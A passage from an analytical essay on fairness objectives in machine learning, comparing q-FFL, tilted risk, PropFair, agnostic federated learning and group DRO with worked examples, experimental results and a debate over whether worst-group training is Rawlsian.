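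The dispute over units disappears under Nash welfare, because rescaling one person's utilities does not change how the options rank. B therefore ranks higher on both readings. Someone who thinks equal proportional gains matter equally does not have to decide whether benefit comes from each use or from average quality, provided that no benefit is the right zero point for everyone.

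## Fair federated learning: penalising high losses more

Switching from counting examples to counting users changes the weights but leaves φ linear. Fairness researchers in federated learning have mostly made φ nonlinear instead. Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, took this idea from alpha-fairness and treated the trained model as the scarce resource.

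### The objectives and their weights

Let fᵢ be client i's average loss and pᵢ its base weight, usually its share of all the examples. Most of the methods minimise the sum of pᵢφ(fᵢ) over clients and differ only in φ. A client's effective weight is again its base weight times the slope of φ at its loss, pᵢφ′(fᵢ).

Li and colleagues' method, q-FFL, raises each client's loss fᵢ to the power q + 1 and divides by q + 1. The derivative with respect to fᵢ is fᵢ^q, so the client's effective weight is pᵢfᵢ^q. (This q is unrelated to the exponent on the number of examples in the previous section.) At q = 0, the method is ordinary federated averaging. If two clients have the same pᵢ and one has twice the loss of the other, it gets twice the weight at q = 1 and 32 times the weight at q = 5.

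*Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) uses an exponential, with a setting t called the tilt. A client's weight depends on differences between losses, so an extra 0.1 of loss multiplies the weight by the same factor whatever the client's starting loss. As t approaches zero, the tilted loss approaches the ordinary average, as *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) sets out. As t grows, it approaches the maximum loss, and *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) notes that optimisation researchers had long used it as a smooth substitute for the maximum.

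*Proportional Fairness in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Malekmohammadi and colleagues, 2022) proposes a version of Nash welfare. Minimising the sum of log losses would favour unequal losses, since the sum is lower for losses of ⅓ and ⅔ than for losses of ½ and ½. The paper's method, PropFair, instead treats M − fᵢ as the client's utility, where M is a constant the trainer chooses, and maximises the weighted sum of the log utilities. With equal base weights and M = 1, this is the Nash rule applied earlier to the three users. As M grows, the weights approach those of federated averaging.

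*Agnostic Federated Learning* (Mohri, Sivek and Suresh, 2019) proposes minimising the highest loss of any client or, more generally, of any mixture of clients that the trainer considers possible.

| Method | Quantity to minimise | Effective weight of client i |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | Σ pᵢfᵢ | pᵢ |
| q-FFL | Σ pᵢfᵢ^(q+1) / (q + 1) | pᵢfᵢ^q |
| Tilted risk | (1/t) log Σ pᵢe^(t·fᵢ) | proportional to pᵢe^(t·fᵢ) |
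| PropFair | −Σ pᵢ log(M − fᵢ) | pᵢ / (M − fᵢ) |
| Agnostic | the largest fᵢ | everything on the worst-served client |

For the three users with equal base weights, q = 1 squares the losses, which favours model B (a mean of 0.207 against 0.250 for C), and q = 2 cubes them, which as before narrowly favours C. The choice switches from B to C at a q of about 1.97, so a small change in q near that value can raise the losses of users 1 and 2 from 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.5 and lower user 3's from 0.7 to 0.5. The same switch happens with tilted risk at a t of about 4.1, and with PropFair when M drops below about 0.78.

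### Heavy users keep their advantage

All the methods except the agnostic one keep the base weight pᵢ as a multiplier. If pᵢ is the client's share of the examples, a heavy user starts with more weight, which the curve has to offset. The table gives user 3's effective weight at model A as a multiple of user 1's. User 3 has eight times user 1's loss and one ninetieth of the data.

| Setting | Equal base weights | Base weights by examples |
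|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 1 | 0.011 |
| Tilted risk, t = 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.016 |
| PropFair, M = 2 | 1.6 | 0.018 |
| q-FFL, q = 1 | 8 | 0.089 |
| q-FFL, q = 2 | 64 | 0.71 |
| q-FFL, q = 3 | 512 | 5.7 |

At q = 1 the method favours clients with high losses, but user 3 still has less than a tenth of user 1's weight. This is why, when each example had equal weight, model C came out ahead only when the losses were raised to at least the fourteenth power (q = 13). PropFair would give the two users equal weight only if M were within 0.01 of user 3's loss. The table uses values of t and M that Zhang and colleagues selected in their own experiments, and these values barely change the order of the weights set by the users' shares of the data.

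An experiment in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2021) shows this interaction. The model predicted from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Its objective raised the losses of five racial groups to a power p and weighted each group by its share of the population. As p rose from 1 towards 32, the Black group, which had a high loss and made up 9.6 per cent of the people, improved first. The Native American group had an even higher loss but made up under 1 per cent of the people, and it improved sharply only at larger values of p.

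A trainer can avoid the problem by making the base weights equal, which all these formulas allow, or by adding the correction instead of multiplying by it. *GIFAIR-FL* (Yue, Nouiehed and Al Kontar, 2021) adds it, by penalising the differences between clients' losses. If every client is its own group, client k's weight becomes pₖ + λrₖ, where λ sets the strength of the penalty and rₖ is the number of clients with lower losses minus the number with higher ones. At model A with λ = 0.25, the three users' weights are 0.4, 0.09 and 0.51, so user 3 has more weight than user 1 despite supplying a single example. But as λ rises, the choice switches directly from A to C, and B is never chosen. When λ is above 0.45, user 1's weight at model A is negative, so the trainer's objective improves when user 1's loss goes up.

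### A power of a loss is not a power of a utility

Although q-FFL resembles alpha-fairness, it transforms losses rather than utilities, and the results differ. It is therefore not a prioritarian rule with α simply replaced by q. Cousins explains why, using the term "malfare" for the total harm to a population, by analogy with "welfare" for its total well-being.

Cousins starts from axioms that economists commonly impose on welfare. The total must rise when anyone's number rises, must not depend on who is who, and must change continuously. People whom a choice does not affect must not influence the ranking, and multiplying everybody's numbers by the same factor must leave the ranking alone. Cousins adds two conditions of scale: doubling every number doubles the total, and if everyone has 1 the total is 1. The only functions that satisfy all of these are the power means,

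Mₚ = (w₁x₁^p + … + wₙxₙ^p)^(1/p)

together with their limits, where the w's are weights that sum to one. The Pigou–Dalton condition then splits the family. If the x's are utilities, evening them out must not lower welfare, which requires p ≤ 1. If they are losses, evening them out must not raise malfare, which requires p ≥ 1. The malfare rules rank outcomes exactly as q-FFL does with q = p − 1.

The two halves share only p = 1, the utilitarian average. If utility is a constant minus loss, they also agree at the extremes, because the person with the highest loss has the lowest utility. Cousins shows that between these points, subtracting losses from a constant never turns a fair malfare rule into a fair welfare rule.

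| Two people are | Unequal option | Equal option | Mean squared loss prefers | Nash welfare (utility = 1 − loss) prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well served | 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.22 each | Equal | Unequal |
| Badly served | 0.7 and 0.9 | 0.82 each | Unequal | Equal |

In both rows, equalising the losses removes a gap of 0.2 and raises the average loss by 0.02. Under squared loss, a person's weight is proportional to their loss, so the worse-off person counts three times as much as the other in the top row but only 9/7 times as much in the bottom row. Under Nash welfare, the ratio is 9/7 in the top row and three in the bottom row. Someone who thinks inequality matters most among people who are already doing badly therefore has a reason to apply a concave function to utilities, as Nash welfare does, instead of using q-FFL.

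Cousins nevertheless recommends working with losses, because machine learning has no neutral way to turn a loss into a utility. A common loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. It has no upper limit, so no constant is sure to exceed it. Choosing a very large constant to be safe makes every rule in the family approach the plain average, and a very large M does the same to PropFair. Zhang and colleagues also have to replace the logarithm with a straight line whenever a loss nears or exceeds M. Transforming losses directly removes the need for M, but it also fixes a zero point at perfect prediction, so ratios of losses, measured from that point, now matter.

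### Unknown users and harder tasks

Mohri and colleagues argue for the worst-client rule mainly from uncertainty about who will use the model. Weighting clients by their data makes sense if the model's users will resemble the people who supplied the examples, which they doubt. They imagine a trainer whose data come mostly from expensive phones, where 70 per cent of owners are technical users. Most phones in the world are of other kinds, and 5 per cent of their owners are technical users. The trainer doesn't know the right mixture, so it guards against the worst one. *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (2026) still starts from the premise that the true weights are unknown and may differ from the shares of data.

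This is closer to the rule for choice under uncertainty than to Rawls's own criterion, which he distinguished from that rule. Mohri and colleagues do add that the result is a kind of fairness, since training cannot sacrifice one client to another. One of their proofs illustrates the drawback. Two clients supply equal amounts of data, and the model must use the same probability of a "yes" answer for both. The answer is always yes for client 1 and yes half the time, at random, for client 2.

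| Rule | Probability of "yes" | Client 1's loss | Client 2's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average loss | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Lowest worst-client loss | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Equal distance from each client's best | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.92 |

Mohri and colleagues use the first two rows to show that averaging can leave the worst-off client with a higher loss than necessary, however much data there is. To lower client 2's loss by 0.14, the worst-client rule gives client 1, whose answers are perfectly predictable, a model no better than a coin toss.

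The bottom row comes from Erraji, Perrot and Bellet (2026), *Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*. They object that losses are not comparable across clients when some people's data are noisier or harder to predict. If all clients must have the same loss, nobody can do better than the client with the hardest task could do alone. So they measure each client's gap, which is the loss under the shared model minus the lowest loss a model could reach on that client's data alone, and penalise the variance of the gaps. In Mohri's example, the lowest possible losses are 0 for client 1 and 0.69 for client 2. Client 1 has the larger gap under the plain average, so equalising the gaps moves the model away from client 2. Penalising high losses moves it the other way, though both methods are presented as fair.

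Suppose the best loss each of the three users could get alone is the lowest in their column, which is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 respectively. The largest gap is then 0.4 under models A and C and 0.2 under B, so B is the fairest by this measure, although C has the lowest worst loss. This again raises the problem of comparing levels of well-being. Erraji and colleagues set each person's zero point at the best loss achievable for them, so someone whose accent or handwriting no model can follow has no claim to extra weight for that reason. The zero point is also hard to measure for light users, because a flexible model can fit a single example perfectly and make the best achievable loss look like zero.

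Light users create a different problem for the worst-client rule. Zhang and colleagues describe two clients with the same underlying pattern but only four examples each, which happen to point in opposite directions. Guarding against the worse of the two can produce a model that is wrong half the time on new data, when a simple model would be wrong a tenth of the time. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) avoids this by pooling clients into larger groups and protecting the worst group. PropFair avoids it because a client with few examples has a small pᵢ, but this also limits how much a light user's bad service can count.

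### Experiments with q-FFL and PropFair

Li and colleagues tested q-FFL in 2019 on four datasets: artificial data for 100 devices, readings from 23 vehicle sensors, tweets from 1,101 accounts, and lines from 31 speaking roles in Shakespeare. Of these sources, only the Twitter accounts resemble users. Each cell below gives, in per cent, the average accuracy over all examples, then the average accuracy for the worst-served tenth of devices.

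| Data | Weighting by examples | Weighting devices equally | q-FFL | Chosen q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 80.8 / 18.8 | 82.2 / 30.0 | 79.0 / 31.1 | 1 |
| Vehicle sensors | 87.3 / 43.0 | 86.8 / 45.4 | 87.7 / 69.9 | 5 |
| Tweets | 65.1 / 15.9 | 66.6 / 21.1 | 66.5 / 23.0 | 1 |
| Shakespeare | 51.1 / 39.7 | 50.9 / 41.0 | 52.1 / 42.1 | 0.001 |

The worst-served tenth of devices gained on every dataset, usually with little harm to the average. On the artificial data and the tweets, counting devices equally, without the curve, produces most of that gain. The curve adds a large gain only for the vehicle sensors. These hold similar amounts of data, so changing the unit of averaging could have little effect.

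The curve probably did not cause the Shakespeare result. With q at 0.001, doubling a client's loss raises its weight by less than a tenth of one per cent. More likely explanations are chance and the training procedure, which takes shorter steps whenever q is positive. Whether average accuracy on Shakespeare improved also depends on the unit being averaged. It rose by one percentage point if each example counts equally, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent if each speaking role does.

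In 2022 Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on the Shakespeare text dataset and on three image datasets, which they split artificially among 10 or 20 clients. These figures are the average accuracy over clients, then the accuracy for the worst tenth of clients.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 63.6 / 53.5 | 29.9 / 25.3 | 16.1 / 11.8 | 50.5 / 48.3 |
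| q-FFL | 57.3 / 47.3 | 28.5 / 23.3 | **18.8** / 13.1 | 50.7 / 48.8 |
| Tilted risk | 63.8 / 56.2 | 30.4 / 26.5 | 16.4 / 11.6 | 50.9 / 48.5 |
| PropFair | **64.8** / **58.1** | **31.8** / **28.9** | 18.0 / **13.5** | 52.3 / 49.8 |
| Agnostic | 64.3 / 56.2 | 30.3 / 25.5 | 16.4 / 12.3 | **52.5** / **50.1** |

PropFair did best for the worst-served tenth of clients on the image datasets, and the agnostic method did best for them on Shakespeare. On CIFAR-10, q-FFL's accuracy was about six points below federated averaging's for both the average client and the worst client. Its q was 0.1, so doubling a client's loss raised that client's weight by only 7 per cent. The two methods therefore had nearly the same objective, and the difference in accuracy must come largely from how they were trained. The agnostic method also had a higher average accuracy than federated averaging on all four datasets,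 although it is not designed to maximise the average. Zhang and colleagues suspect that federated averaging had trouble reaching its own optimum. The results therefore reflect the training procedures at least as much as the ethical rules.

Zhang and colleagues also left out the people for whom the base weights matter most. They dropped every Shakespeare role with fewer than 10,000 examples and redrew the image splits when some client had too few examples.

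### Choosing the curvature

Li and colleagues tried nine values of q between 0.001 and 15. Using held-out data, they picked the value that most reduced the variance of accuracy across devices while keeping average accuracy within 1 per cent of the ordinary model's. This rule gave a q of 5 for the vehicle sensors and 0.001 for Shakespeare. If these values are read as moral views, the same team gave the badly served strong priority on one dataset and almost none on the other. The team held constant the loss in average accuracy it would accept, so q depended on the dataset.

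Limiting the drop in average accuracy matters because variance alone is a poor guide. On the artificial data, Li and colleagues report results for a range of values of q, the parameter that sets how heavily high losses are penalised.

| q | Average accuracy | Worst tenth | Best tenth | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.8% | 18.8% | 100% | 724 |
| 1 | 79.0% | 31.1% | 100% | 472 |
| 2 | 74.7% | 32.2% | 99.9% | 410 |
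| 5 | 67.2% | 30.0% | 94.3% | 369 |

As q rises from 2 to 5, the variance keeps falling, but the worst-served tenth do slightly worse and everyone else does much worse. Philosophers call this levelling down, and neither a prioritarian nor a defender of maximin would accept it. Erraji and colleagues saw the same pattern in their own method. Once the penalty passed a certain strength, the worst-placed clients stopped benefiting and overall performance fell.

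Zhang and colleagues tried q at 0.1, 1 and 5, and kept 0.1 for every dataset because it performed best. Training with q at 5 often failed to converge. The moral positions they could choose from therefore depended partly on which values of q worked in training. Li and colleagues also trained models with several values of q and let each device keep the one that suited it. For the vehicle sensors, this gave an average of 88.5 per cent and 70.0 for the worst tenth, both slightly above the single model's figures. This approach takes more computation but removes some of the conflict between clients, since they no longer have to share one model.

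Later work has not settled on a value for q. *FAIRVAR* (2025) still describes it as adjustable to "the desired level of fairness". Carey and Wu (2025), in *Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification*, criticise most papers for choosing a notion of fairness arbitrarily. They offer a method whose settings correspond to four theories: equal performance, the highest average, Rawls's priority for the least advantaged, and desert, which rewards contribution. They report that it achieves each aim separately and matches or surpasses earlier methods designed for a single aim.

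These labels are less firm than they appear. Carey and Wu class q-FFL as a compromise between utilitarianism and Rawls but tilted risk as egalitarian, although both move from minimising the average loss to minimising the worst client's loss as their parameter grows. They also class federated averaging as utilitarian without distinguishing versions that weight clients by how much data they have from versions that don't.

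Their method sets client weights using aleatoric uncertainty, the unpredictability in a client's data that more data would not remove. A client with high uncertainty can be disadvantaged or a poor contributor. Carey and Wu give the example of a hospital with blurry brain scans. If it could not afford better scanners, they say, the network may want a model that works equally well everywhere. If it could afford them but chose not to buy them, the network may want to favour the hospitals that did. The uncertainty score could be the same in both cases, so the trainer has to find out why the scans are blurry before choosing the setting.

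## Worst-group training: minimising the highest group loss

The fair federated methods assume a fixed population of users, so they don't address Li's worry that badly served people will stop using a system and stop contributing data. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled this as a feedback loop and proposed a form of worst-group training to stop it. Their main example was a speech recogniser that makes more errors on minority accents.

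### Users who leave

In the model, a company retrains its system in rounds. If group k has λₖ users and an average loss of Rₖ in one round, the number expected in the next is

λₖ × ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

where ν(Rₖ) is the share of users who stay, which falls as the loss rises, and bₖ is the number of newcomers.

One example has two groups whose right answers are −1 and 1. The system has to give everyone the same number, a person's loss is the squared distance from their right answer, and the share who stay is e^(−loss). If the groups are equally large, the answer with the lowest average loss is 0. Both groups then have a loss of 1, and 37 per cent of each stay. But if one group becomes slightly larger by chance, the answer with the lowest average loss moves towards it, fewer of its members leave, and its lead grows by about 10 per cent a round. Eventually the system gives everyone that group's answer.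 The average loss falls from 1 to almost 0 and the number of users rises, so a company that tracks only these two figures will think the product is improving.

Companies often don't know which group a user belongs to, so Hashimoto and colleagues designed an objective that requires only a lower limit on the smallest group's share of users. The trainer minimises the average loss under the least favourable reweighting of the examples within a certain distance of the original data. If that distance is large enough, this worst-case average is at least as high as any group's loss, so lowering it limits how badly any group can fare. In practice, the trainer picks a threshold η and minimises the average of (loss − η)², counting examples with a loss below η as zero.

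An example's weight is then proportional to how far its loss exceeds η. At model A, with η = 0.5, the combined weights of the three users' examples are in the ratio 0 to 0.9 to 0.3. The heavy user gets no weight, but user 2 still gets three times as much as user 3, who is worse served, because the method still weights examples rather than users. It can also fail to prioritise badly served groups, because a few members of a well-served group can take up most of the weight if their losses are very high.

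In a simulation with two groups of equal size, ordinary training worked well for both at first, but on most runs one group's accuracy fell quickly after about 300 rounds. With the robust objective, accuracy stayed at about 80 per cent.

Hashimoto and colleagues also ran a user study, with autocomplete models trained on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They recruited 1,000 people through Amazon's online task marketplace, Mechanical Turk. Each person retyped ten tweets in one dialect with the help of one model, rated the experience from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using the system. The researchers put these answers into the retention model instead of following real users over time. For the minority dialect, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share who would stay from 0.70 to 0.85. Both figures fell slightly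 for the majority dialect.

The study can't show what speakers of African-American English want, because the researchers did not ask participants about their background. Lundgard (2020), in *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, makes this objection and adds that some speakers might feel insulted if a phone predicted their slang. But the participants' comments suggest that they valued help with slang more than help with common words.

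### Group DRO

A trainer who knows each example's group can minimise the highest group loss directly. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave an algorithm for this, known as group distributionally robust optimisation or group DRO:

1. Give every group on a list the same weight.
2. Pick a group at random, draw an example from it and compute the loss.
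3. Multiply the group's weight by e^(s × loss), where s is a step size, and rescale all the weights so that they sum to one.
4. Change the model's parameters to lower the loss on that example, with a step proportional to the group's weight, and return to step 2.

Suppose each of the three users is a group, the current model is A and s is 1. After one draw from each group, the weights are 0.21, 0.35 and 0.43. After ten draws from each, if the losses stayed the same, they would be 0.001, 0.12 and 0.88. These are the exponential weights of tilted risk, with a tilt that keeps growing as long as one group's loss stays higher than the others'. An earlier version of the algorithm put all the weight on the worst group at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable.

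They tested the method on three datasets, each with a misleading shortcut. In Waterbirds, they pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds, so that 95 per cent of waterbirds appeared over water and 95 per cent of landbirds over land. A model can do well on average by using the background, but it will fail on the 56 waterbirds (of 4,795 training images) that appear over land. In CelebA, the task is to tell blond hair from dark in photographs of celebrities' faces. Its smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770 images. In MultiNLI, the task is to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction. Each cell below gives the average accuracy on new data, then the worst-group accuracy, in per cent.

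| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, standard settings | 97.3 / 60.0 | 94.8 / 41.1 | 82.5 / 65.7 |
| Group DRO, standard settings | 97.4 / 76.9 | 94.7 / 41.1 | 82.0 / 66.4 |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 93.8 / 6.7 | 94.6 / 25.0 | 82.8 / 66.0 |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 93.2 / **86.0** | 91.8 / **88.3** | 81.4 / **77.7** |

With standard settings, group DRO made no difference on CelebA and hardly any on MultiNLI, because the networks are large enough to memorise their training data. Both methods got at least 99 per cent of the training examples right in every group, so the highest group loss was already close to zero and group DRO could barely lower it. The groups differed only on new examples, which the objective doesn't include.

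The remedy was strong regularisation, which keeps the model from fitting its training data perfectly, either by stopping training early or by penalising large parameters. The model then has to make errors somewhere, and the objective determines where. On Waterbirds with a strong penalty, ordinary training got 35.7 per cent of the worst group's training examples right, and group DRO got 97.5 per cent. The penalty lowered that group's accuracy on new data from 60.0 to 21.3 per cent under ordinary training, but raised it from 76.9 to 84.6 per cent under group DRO.

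### Weights that have no effect

The same problem affects any choice of weights. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. The weights made a large difference early on, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relation to the share of images that a network labelled as dogs. For each weighting, the researchers took a majority vote over nine networks with different random starting points. On average, 82 per cent of the 17 weightings agreed on the label of a new image. When the researchers changed only the starting point, agreement was 78 per cent.

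If every training loss is near zero, every weighted sum of them is near zero too. Many different models can reach near-zero loss, and the training procedure determines which one the engineer gets. According to earlier theory, training a simple linear model converges to the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes, which depends on where the examples lie and not on their weights. So an engineer can give one group 256 times the weight of another, and describe this as a moral priority, without changing how the finished model treats anyone.

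Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, which penalises the squared size of the parameters, restored some of the effect, but that dropout, another common form of regularisation, did not. The strength of the priority therefore depends on a setting that has no apparent connection with it. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same pattern in newer experiments, including the difference between L2 regularisation and dropout.

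These results concern classifiers that can fit their training data. A keyboard model can't reach zero loss, because the same opening words have many possible continuations. Sagawa and colleagues note that trade-offs between losses arise naturally in models that generate text. The choice between counting examples and counting users therefore matters for Gboard, though it might not for an image classifier trained to convergence.

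Even when weights have an effect, a group's training loss can be a poor guide to how well the group will fare, because a model memorises small groups more easily than it learns to generalise from them. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. On Waterbirds with a strong penalty, this raised the worst group's accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent but lowered the average from 96.6 to 93.7. When C was too large, the small groups gained at the expense of the large ones.

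They also compared group DRO with a simpler method that gives every group the same fixed weight, this time tuning the regularisation separately for each method. The figures are worst-group accuracies.

| Data | Ordinary | Equal weight per group | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On the two image datasets, averaging over groups instead of examples produced over 85 per cent of the gain. This resembles the q-FFL results, where most of the gain often came from counting each device equally. On MultiNLI, weighting groups equally made the results worse, apparently because the model concentrated on the rare group and neglected others that were harder to fit. Group DRO avoids this because it raises a group's weight when its loss is high, regardless of its size.

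Sagawa and colleagues prove that some set of fixed weights does as well as group DRO if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in the model's parameters. If the loss isn't convex, such weights may not exist. Suppose two groups have losses of 0 and 1 under one model, 1 and 0 under another, and 0.6 each under a third. The worst-group rule selects the third model. No weighted average does, because the third model's average is always 0.6, while the model with zero loss for the more heavily weighted group averages at most 0.5.

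The mathematical guarantee for group DRO assumes convexity. Neural networks are not convex, so the guarantee does not cover the models that people train with it. Khan and Xu (2026), in *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems*, still describe reliable algorithms for a broader class of nonconvex problems as "largely unexplored". They prove that their method reaches a point where small changes no longer help, but that point may not be the model with the lowest worst-group loss. Anyone who adopts the worst-group rule therefore has to check on new data whether training has achieved a low worst-group loss.

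### What the list of groups decides

The worst-group rule applies between groups, but within each group the trainer still takes an average. *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* (Rigobon, 2023) describes this as a Rawlsian rule between groups and a utilitarian one inside them. The choice of groups can matter as much as the rule. The highest group losses for the three users, with examples counted equally inside each group, are as follows.

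| Groups on the list | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three users together | **0.152** | 0.295 | 0.5 |
| User 1; users 2 and 3 | 0.62 | **0.3** | 0.5 |
| Users 1 and 2; user 3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | **0.5** |
| User 1; user 2 (user 3 not listed) | 0.6 | **0.3** | 0.5 |

The same rule and data can lead to any of the three models. User 3 gets the model that serves them best only if they have a group to themselves. If they share a group with user 2, who has nine times as many examples, their loss of 0.7 under model B hardly affects the result. If they are not on the list, their loss has no effect.

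The groups in the standard tests are also not groups of users. Sagawa and colleagues defined them by combining the right answer with a misleading feature, such as waterbirds against a land background, because they wanted to stop models from taking shortcuts. Mislabelling a bird doesn't harm the bird, and it may not harm a blond man if a model classifies his hair as dark. The experiments show that the method can raise accuracy for a neglected category, but not whether it makes badly served people better off. The autocomplete study, despite its faults, is still more direct evidence on that question.

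Worst-group training can help even when the list of groups is imperfect. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment without labels for sex, using instead a related feature, whether the person was wearing lipstick, and four mostly irrelevant ones, such as smiling and wearing glasses. Combined with hair colour, these made 64 groups. Accuracy for the worst of the original four groups was 78.9 per cent, compared with 86.7 per cent when training used the exact groups and 37.8 per cent with ordinary training. This worked because lipstick is a good indicator of sex in photographs of celebrities, and it would not help with a disadvantage that no listed feature tracks.

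However, Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022) prove in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond* that even the best possible algorithm needs more examples as the list of groups grows, roughly in proportion to the number of groups once there are many. Their result assumes convex losses.

People may also decline to state their sex or race, and a guess could be wrong or could reveal what they wanted to hide. Instead of guessing, Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, therefore assign the unlabelled examples to groups in whatever way makes the worst group's loss highest, while keeping each group close to its known share of the population. If the true assignment is among those allowed, which is very likely with enough data, the resulting loss is at least as high as the true worst-group loss.

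Minimising the highest loss of any individual requires no list of groups. Rigobon points out that outliers, which data scientists usually discard as noise, then determine the result. Hashimoto and colleagues similarly worried that someone could sabotage a system trained with their own method by submitting examples with high losses, which would look just like examples from a badly served minority.

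### Softer rules

Soma and colleagues warn that a few outlier groups can make group DRO too pessimistic, particularly if another algorithm generated the groups. One remedy is to cap each group's weight. With a cap of 1/k, the trainer minimises the average loss of the k worst groups. Setting k = 2 avoids maximin's awkward ranking of model C above model D (losses of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.51), since the two highest losses average 0.5 for C and 0.26 for D.

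If every example is its own group, the same limit gives conditional value at risk, a measure from finance. The trainer chooses a fraction p and minimises the average loss over the fraction p of examples with the highest losses. When p is 100 per cent, this is the ordinary per-example average. For the three users' hundred examples, a trainer picks model A if p is above 24 per cent, B if it is between 2 and 24 per cent, and C if it is below 2 per cent. User 3's only example makes up 1 per cent of the data, so it can determine the choice only if p is very small.

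Both rules belong to a family in which the trainer sorts the group losses from highest to lowest, multiplies them by fixed weights that never increase down the list, and adds up the results. Group DRO puts all the weight on the highest loss. If the weights decline steeply enough, the rule becomes the tie-breaking refinement of maximin that Chen and Hooker prefer.

Tie-breaking matters because pure worst-group training gives no reason to reduce any loss but the highest. Suppose a model E gives the three users losses of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5. It is better than C for two of them and no worse for the third, yet the highest loss is 0.5 under both. In 2020 Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro proposed a version of minimax training that rules out C when a model like E is available. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, describe its extra condition as Pareto efficiency,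 which excludes any model if one group's accuracy could be improved without reducing another's. The condition gives no reason to choose model D over C, because moving from C to D raises user 3's loss by 0.01. A trainer who thinks that increase is justified has to give up strict priority for the worst-off.

How much the average result must worsen also depends on the model. Rigobon applied tilted risk to individual losses on several real datasets and found that a more complex model could improve both the average and the worst result.

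### Is it Rawlsian?

Hashimoto and colleagues called their work "a direct instantiation" of Rawls's theory of justice, with predictive accuracy as the resource to distribute. Lokhande and colleagues later called the worst-group objective the "Rawlsian criterion", and *Rawlsian Fair Adaptation of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) proposed a "Rawls classifier" that treats accuracy as utility.

Lundgard argues that worst-group training misapplies Rawls's difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged. Rawls ranks this principle below equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and a society may not trade either away to improve the position of the worst-off. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) stresses the same order. Worst-group training applies the difference principle on its own. Rigobon accepts this and assumes that the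 two higher-ranked principles already hold.

Accuracy is also a poor stand-in for primary goods, which include rights, liberties and opportunities as well as income. Better predictions are at most a means to something people want, and Lundgard's example of unwelcome slang shows they may not even be that. Rawls meant his principles for major social institutions, which he called the "basic structure of society". *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022) says it is unclear how these principles apply to particular machine learning problems. Lundgard doubts that such a broad theory belongs in the design of a texting app.

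The point about scope seems to me the hardest to answer for consumer products.

It has less force where a model helps decide who gets a job or a loan, since those decisions affect people's income and opportunities. But Hashimoto and colleagues say their method is unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions, the settings where an appeal to Rawls would be most natural. They warn that the minority it protects may not be the one that has suffered discrimination.

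Hertweck and colleagues object that worst-group training can fail the worst-off people. Suppose nine members of one group have a loss of 0.1 and the tenth has 0.9, while all ten members of another group have 0.4. The group averages are 0.18 and 0.4, so the trainer tries to lower the second group's loss and would accept a change that raised the loss of the first group's tenth member to 1. Hertweck and colleagues suggest looking at the worst-off 5 per cent of individuals instead, and checking separately whether some groups are over-represented among them.

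As Hertweck and colleagues acknowledge, though, Rawls himself illustrated the difference principle with the average expectations of social classes and spoke of a "representative man" for the worst-off. Rigobon interprets the group version as a thinner veil of ignorance, behind which people know how each group fares but not which group they belong to. On this view, the individual version is closer to Rawls because it leaves people less certain about their position.

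Defenders can also argue for the rule without the difference principle, by appealing to the uncertainty Mohri and colleagues describe about who will use the model. Sagawa and colleagues do this when they assume that future users could be any mixture of the listed groups. Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, develops the argument as a game in which a Dæmon designs a world and a hostile Angel then decides which of its inhabitants the Dæmon will become. The Angel's permitted choices work like the set of permissible weightings in Echenique and colleagues' rule. Depending on how limited those choices are, the result is maximin at one extreme, the average at the other, or a rule in between, such as those based on sorted losses.

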